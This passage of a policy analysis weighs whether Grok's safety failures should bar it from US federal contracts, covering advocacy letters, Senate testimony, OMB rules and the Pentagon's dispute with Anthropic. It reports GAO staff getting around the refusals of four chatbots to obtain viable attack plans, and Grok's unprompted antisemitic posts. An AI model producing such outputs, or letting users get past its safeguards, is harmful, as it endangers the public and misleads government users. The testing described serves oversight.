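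This argument concerns the integrity of the process. If xAI got improper help, the remedy would be an investigation and perhaps a new competition, even if Grok were the safest model on the market. The award could still have been a mistake on safety grounds even if xAI got no such help.

The two complaints overlap at one point. Warren quoted analysts who thought xAI lacked the "reputation or track record" that usually leads to such contracts. A vendor's reputation matters more when the buyer adds the vendor late, perhaps in a hurry, than when it tests the product thoroughly. Warren also worried that the contract did not limit Musk's use of the data xAI collected, which could make it hard for the government to switch suppliers later if xAI proved a poor choice.

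### The charge that Grok breaks the administration's rules

Public Citizen has led the longest campaign against Grok's federal use, arguing mostly that Grok fails the administration's own standards. On 28 August 2025, Public Citizen (2025) and more than 30 other organisations asked OMB to prohibit Grok across the government. Their letter cited Grok's "white genocide" replies, its statements doubting the Holocaust death toll, its "MechaHitler" posts and its climate-denial talking points. They argued that a model with this history could not meet the order's requirements of truth-seeking and neutrality.

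Two features of the letter weaken its case against Grok in particular. It said that no language model should be trusted with federal work until Congress passes strong legislation, so Public Citizen would have opposed buying Grok's competitors too. It also quoted "leading industry experts" who called xAI's failure to publish safety tests reckless, but the article it cited was about criticism from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with xAI for the same contracts. The criticism may still be correct, since xAI did release Grok 4 without a system card.

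After GSA signed its 42-cent deal, the coalition changed its request. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), dated 29 October, asked OMB to suspend Grok until someone had determined whether it complied, and to make xAI's continued eligibility depend on publishing safety test results. This request is more defensible than a ban because a test result could end the suspension. Six weeks later, OMB issued M-26-04, its memo on the Unbiased AI Principles, which named no vendor.

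Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) appeared on 2 February, after users had flooded X with sexualised images made by Grok. The coalition added a demand for a formal investigation into how Grok had entered federal service. It argued that a system capable of producing sexualised depictions of children could not meet any minimum standard for government use. This is the critics' strongest moral example, but it fits the administration's rules poorly. Truth-seeking and neutrality have little to do with sexual images, and M-26-04 mainly covers text. For image tools, agencies need only use the memo, where practicable, as a guide to what documents to request.

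The coalition's other legal argument does not depend on the principles. J.B. Branch, the Public Citizen advocate who has led the coalition's work on Grok, set it out most fully in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* in January 2026. Branch argued that agencies need no new law to stop using Grok. Under OMB's existing memos, agencies are supposed to assess risks before deployment and keep assessing them afterwards, so approval is never permanent. If new evidence reveals risks that an agency cannot adequately reduce, the agency should stop using the system. Branch considered the images to be such evidence and thought the failure was foreseeable, because the coalition had warned the White House about Grok months earlier.

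The suspension Branch has in mind is a pause in using a product, which requires no finding of wrongdoing. Suspension under the procurement rules would bar the whole company from new contracts. He is right that agencies can order such a pause. GSA's October 2026 clause makes it even easier for new contracts by letting the government suspend a model at any time.

His further claim, that the government has an *obligation* to suspend Grok, is harder to defend because the duty to stop in M-25-21 covers only high-impact AI. An agency that could not control the risks would have to stop using Grok to screen benefit claims, but probably would not have to stop using it to draft market research.

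Branch anticipated the complaint that all language models have flaws and that critics are singling out Grok. He replied that other models' risks do not excuse Grok's failures. That would be a good answer for a crime or a clear breach of contract. It is less convincing for a purchase, because an agency that drops Grok will usually buy another model and needs to know whether the replacement is safer.

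Branch made a better point about xAI's assurances. xAI said it had added safeguards against the sexualised images, but independent tests suggested that Grok's separate website and app still produced them. Branch concluded that the fix had either failed or covered only part of the problem, and that in either case the government should not rely on the company's word. This matters for vendor-neutral buying because the vendor supplies the disclosures that M-26-04 requires. A record of unreliable assurances is a good reason to check a vendor's documents more carefully, and a buyer who ignores the record would not know to do so.

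OMB has not publicly said whether anyone has checked Grok against the rules, which is the campaign's central question. In July 2026 Public Citizen filed a freedom-of-information request for any final determinations and said that, as far as it knew, OMB had published none (*FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use*, 2026).

### What Kratsios told the Senate

The coalition relied heavily on testimony that Kratsios, the White House science director, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 10 September 2025. The official transcript, *Senate Hearing 119-284*, contains three exchanges about Grok, and they support the coalition less than its letters suggest.

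Gary Peters of Michigan asked why the administration had bought Grok despite its own standards. Kratsios replied that the administration took truthfulness and accuracy seriously whatever the type of bias, but he did not discuss Grok. Jacky Rosen of Nevada then asked him to commit to keeping AI that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories out of agencies, but he would commit only to carrying out the executive order. When she pressed him, he said that her examples "obviously aren't true seeking and accurate" and that the order was meant to help avoid that type of behaviour. Rosen also told the hearing that xAI had answered none of the questions in a bipartisan letter she had led about Grok's antisemitic posts. If so, that belongs in xAI's safety record too, since the record includes how a vendor responds to its failures.

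Edward Markey of Massachusetts first asked whether a model would break the rules if it stated that its maker had intentionally trained it to adopt a political viewpoint. Kratsios said yes, if the model was not truth-seeking or accurate. Markey then read out a post in which Grok said xAI had tried to train it "to appeal to the right", and asked whether xAI should be disqualified. Kratsios again said "Yes", but immediately tied the answer to guidance that OMB had not yet written.

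The coalition's October letter presents Kratsios's answer to the hypothetical as if it came after Markey showed the Grok post, so it reads like a verdict on Grok. The letter leaves out his second "Yes", even though it would have helped the coalition more. It concludes that Kratsios officially acknowledged that Grok's outputs violated the order. The February letter claims he "confirmed" that models producing Holocaust denial are in violation, although nobody mentioned Holocaust denial in these exchanges.

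Kratsios conceded that antisemitic outputs of the kind Rosen described fail the truth-seeking standard, but he did not say that Grok as a product had failed it. His answers to Markey add little, because they were conditional and a chatbot's statements about its own training are unreliable.

### Applying M-26-04 to the July 2025 posts

Grok's posts on X in July 2025 could not have breached M-26-04, because the memo did not yet exist and it covers models that agencies buy. But suppose an agency had bought Grok on the memo's terms and the government version had then produced the same posts.

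The truth-seeking principle applies when users ask for factual information or analysis. Shapero's *Grok drama raises questions about AI regulation* reported that Grok made sweeping generalisations about people with Jewish surnames and repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood. Those claims are false, and they would clearly breach the principle if a user had asked for facts. The reply that named Hitler as the best person to deal with certain posts is a harder case, because xAI could say that the user wanted an opinion. An agency would probably say that the user had asked for analysis, and it would have the stronger argument.

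Neutrality depends partly on intent, since the ban on partisan or ideological judgments covers only those that developers "intentionally encode". There is no evidence that anyone at xAI intended Grok to praise Hitler, and the company said it had meant to retire the instructions it blamed. But there is good evidence that xAI wanted Grok to lean a certain way. Shapero reported that in June 2025 Musk objected to an answer about right-wing violence, said he was working on it, and later asked users for "divisive facts" to help retrain the model. xAI then told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. An agency would have to decide whether that counts as encoding an ideological judgment. xAI would say it had asked for candour, since Musk wanted claims that were factually true. The agency could reply that telling a model to favour claims that offend one political side is itself a judgment.

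xAI would have two further defences, because the principle allows judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. It could point out that many users had baited the bot, but some of the Nazi references were unprompted. It could also point to its published instructions. That would work for the line about politically incorrect claims, which was public, but not so well for old passages that were supposed to be out of use. On balance, an agency could reasonably find a breach of truth-seeking and would have a contestable case on neutrality.

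Under xAI's current deals, the memo probably covers much of the everyday work on GenAI.mil but not Grok's classified uses, where a failure could do the most harm. The memo applies to the military departments but exempts national security systems, which by statute include classified networks but not routine administrative work such as payroll and logistics.

For contracts older than the memo, agencies have only the looser duty that Hickok criticised as weak scrutiny. It is also unclear whether the duty covers xAI's July 2025 award, which appears to have been an other transaction agreement rather than a procurement contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

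Even if the memo applies and an agency finds a breach, xAI would very likely keep its contract. Vought told agencies to write terms that support termination for default when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action", and xAI deleted the faulty code within a day. An agency might argue that the weakness lies in the model and that deleting code did not really correct it, but it would need test results to prove this.

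The memo also has no term for repeated faults. xAI's controls over Grok's instructions failed in May 2025 and again in July, and the company fixed the immediate problem each time. A vendor could repeat this pattern for years without ever refusing to take corrective action. An agency could respond by declining to renew the contract or by ending it for the government's convenience, as federal contracts generally allow. The memo neither requires nor forbids agencies to act on a vendor's safety record in this way.

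## What the disagreement turns on, and what the Anthropic case shows

Whether Grok's safety record should affect federal contracts depends on whether that record predicts how the government version behaves, whether Grok is worse than its rivals, and whether officials can judge a vendor's conduct fairly. The best evidence on fairness comes from 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its limits on military use and two federal courts disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful.

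### Does Grok's public record predict how the government version behaves?

Grok's posts in July 2025 don't settle this, because xAI blamed the bot's instructions while Musk partly blamed the underlying model, which Grok for Government may also use.

Government versions of AI models can differ a lot from public ones. Anthropic's lawsuit made unusual detail about these differences public, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets it out. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that records risk scores but cannot block anything. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic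 helped fix the problem.

So xAI can fairly say that a public bot's behaviour is weak evidence about a government product. But the difference may not favour Grok. If Grok for Government also has lighter filters than the public bot, they will catch fewer of the underlying model's faults.

A company's working habits are more likely to carry over to the government version. The May and July 2025 episodes both involved weak control over changes to Grok's instructions, and a buyer should expect the same weakness there unless xAI follows stricter procedures. The sexualised images of early 2026 matter less for a text tool, though xAI could be just as slow to respond to problems with the government version.

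House Democrats had asked whether Musk could alter Grok for Government's answers. The Anthropic case suggests the Pentagon can prevent such changes. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model running on Pentagon systems. To update Claude, Anthropic must supply a new model, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The same arrangement for Grok would remove much of the risk of a sudden change. The Pentagon would also need to control the system prompt, which is much easier to change than a model.

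Grok's accreditation at Impact Level 5 does not settle these questions, because it covers only the security of the hosting environment. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's portal after "months of security testing". Such testing may not cover whether a model's answers are accurate or whether users can manipulate it.

Anthropic's history shows that the accreditation settles little. Claude received Impact Level 5 authorisation in June 2025, and Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon still declared the company a national security risk in March 2026.

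Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud providers test the model's behaviour by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its responses with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations. Results from the same tests on Grok for Government would be much better evidence of how it behaves than anything Grok posted on X, and they would let outsiders judge whether the concerns that the National Security Agency and GSA reportedly raised still apply.

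### Is Grok worse than its rivals?

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested the public versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four models produced viable plans for attacks, each in less than 12 hours.

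GAO's staff tested two scenarios, one involving a bomb and the other economic damage, each on two of the models. Every model's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the staff got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the models' plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but the models assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

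The test does not show whether Grok was worse than the others. GAO labelled the results Platform A to Platform D and did not disclose which model received which scenario, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Even if GAO had named the models, one trial per model on two different tasks could not support a ranking. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and all four companies said their products had improved since the test.

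GAO also tested for a different kind of failure from the one in July 2025. Its staff persistently tried to get dangerous help from the models, whereas some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted. An employee drafting a memo is more likely to encounter an unprompted failure. The four models could be equally easy to misuse and still differ in how often they offend or mislead ordinary users.

GAO's result creates a problem for anyone who wants a gate, a condition that a vendor must meet to win or keep a contract. All four vendors would have failed a gate requiring that no determined user could get a viable attack plan, and all four would have passed one requiring that the model have safeguards. A gate is useful only if it measures something on which vendors differ and sets the threshold between them.

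That takes a lot of testing. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of hostile prompts and another to 2%. If a tester sends each model 300 prompts, the worse model will do at least as well as the safer one about one time in five by chance. With 3,000 prompts each, that would almost never happen. The tester would also have to use the same prompts for every model and fix the pass mark before seeing any scores, because otherwise an official could pick one that excluded a company they disliked.

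A fairer comparison might count the kinds of responses each model gives. Kevin Walsh of GAO said that one company had reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got redirections to something less harmful. A buyer would learn far more from the same tally for all four models, on identical prompts, than from four failures.

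Government reviewers reportedly found Grok more vulnerable than other models. If they used the same tests on each model, an agency may already have a basis for setting a threshold. Without their methods and scores, the public evidence more strongly supports the claim that Grok has had unusually bad failures than the claim that it is now the least safe model an agency could buy.

### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

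Anthropic's usage policy for military customers had always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon used Claude on these terms for about two years.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

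Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to develop autonomous weapons without human involvement, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. The dispute was mainly about who would decide whether AI could be used in these ways.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that one of Anthropic's limits made operations harder to plan. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over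 lawful military uses. But ending the contract would have removed much of that uncertainty, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would either formally declare it a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude it as a supplier on national security grounds, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

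The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

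### Why the two courts disagreed

On 27 August, U.S. District Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that one of the designations was unlawful. The law behind that designation defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that this definition applies to covert acts, not to open disagreement about contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

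Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process by acting before it could respond. She found that Hegseth had not shown that he considered less drastic measures, as the law requires. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

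On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law on supply-chain security. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude in its systems posed a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

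The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws, but both also had to decide why the Pentagon acted. In the majority's favor, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the exclusion followed its refusal to accept the term. On the other side, a buyer that merely dislikes a seller's terms can usually go elsewhere. Hegseth also accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement, and the Pentagon's own risk memo cited the company's hostility in the press. The Pentagon probably stopped buying Claude because of the contract dispute, and it probably went so much further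 partly because of the public quarrel.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* links Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent to the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she almost certainly thought Anthropic did not meet. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argued that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

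On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The panel's ruling is therefore an uncertain precedent.

### Does the Anthropic case support judging vendors by their conduct?

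Critics of Grok can read the Anthropic case as proof that the government already excludes vendors for conduct. In its risk memo, the Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's behavior in negotiations and in the press, and it identified no technical way for the company to sabotage a deployed model. If the government can weigh that kind of conduct, it can presumably also weigh a vendor's repeated failure to control its chatbot.

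The judges' remarks at the May hearing would support this argument. Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit Grok. If unpredictability and a lack of trust in the vendor are enough to justify a supply-chain risk label, a future defense secretary could probably use the same law against xAI. CCIA, a technology trade group, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of where they stand.

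Defenders of the administration can reply that refusing a contract term is different from having a poor safety record. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI services contract include the "any lawful use" term. A vendor that refuses the term cannot get the contract, and officials don't have to assess its safety record. xAI accepted the term and Anthropic did not, so a single rule explains why the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil and left out Claude.

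That reply justifies refusing to buy Claude, but not the designation, which has no end date and also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth was judging the company when he went beyond declining a contract, and the Pentagon can no longer say that it doesn't exclude vendors by name.

The case also weakens the critics' position, because it supports the worry that officials with the power to judge a vendor's conduct would use it for political ends. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to stop using its products. Jones (2026), in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, quoted the trade group's president, Matt Schruers, who said the ruling should alarm any government contractor.

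The Anthropic case may also make other vendors less candid about their models' weaknesses. Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous warfare partly by describing what its model could not do reliably. Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

Lin's ruling suggests that officials could judge conduct more fairly by telling the vendor what they propose to do, disclosing the unclassified evidence and letting the vendor respond before they act. They could also consider lesser measures, such as barring a model from certain tasks. Ordinary suspension and debarment procedures protect vendors more in these ways than the supply-chain laws do, so they would be a better route for anyone who wanted to exclude xAI over Grok. But a fair procedure doesn't define what counts as unsafe, and officials would still need evidence from someone with no stake in the result.

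### Could outside audits provide the evidence?

Outside auditors might eventually provide some of it. In September 2026 the White House signed an accord with AI companies. *What's In A Name?*, a November alert from the law firm Arnold & Porter, described the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December Reuters report, said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

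SpaceX owns xAI, so its audit should cover Grok, but if the agreement is narrow, an auditor could satisfy it without looking closely at the government version. A good audit of internal controls would examine who can change Grok's instructions, who reviews the changes, and what happens when something goes wrong. This is the part of xAI's record most likely to carry over to Grok for Government, but the audit would not show how that version answers questions.

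The companies will hire the auditors themselves, which gives an auditor some reason to avoid offending its client. The hiring deadline is a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may start work without shared standards. If each auditor applies its own tests, a buyer will not be able to compare SpaceX's result with Google's.

Buyers might not see the results. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of an earlier White House process on advanced AI remained confidential. Confidentiality may make sense when a finding would help an attacker, but a contracting officer needs at least a summary of the standards the company met and the problems it has not fixed.

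If agencies get the audit results, they should share them, because one agency's review could save others from repeating the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

Even without a new law, an agency could probably ask every bidder for an audit summary under OMB's December 2025 memo and give a lower score to a company that refused. Requiring bidders to pass an audit would also take a shared standard, a pass mark set in advance, and a way for smaller vendors outside the accord to get an equivalent audit they could afford.
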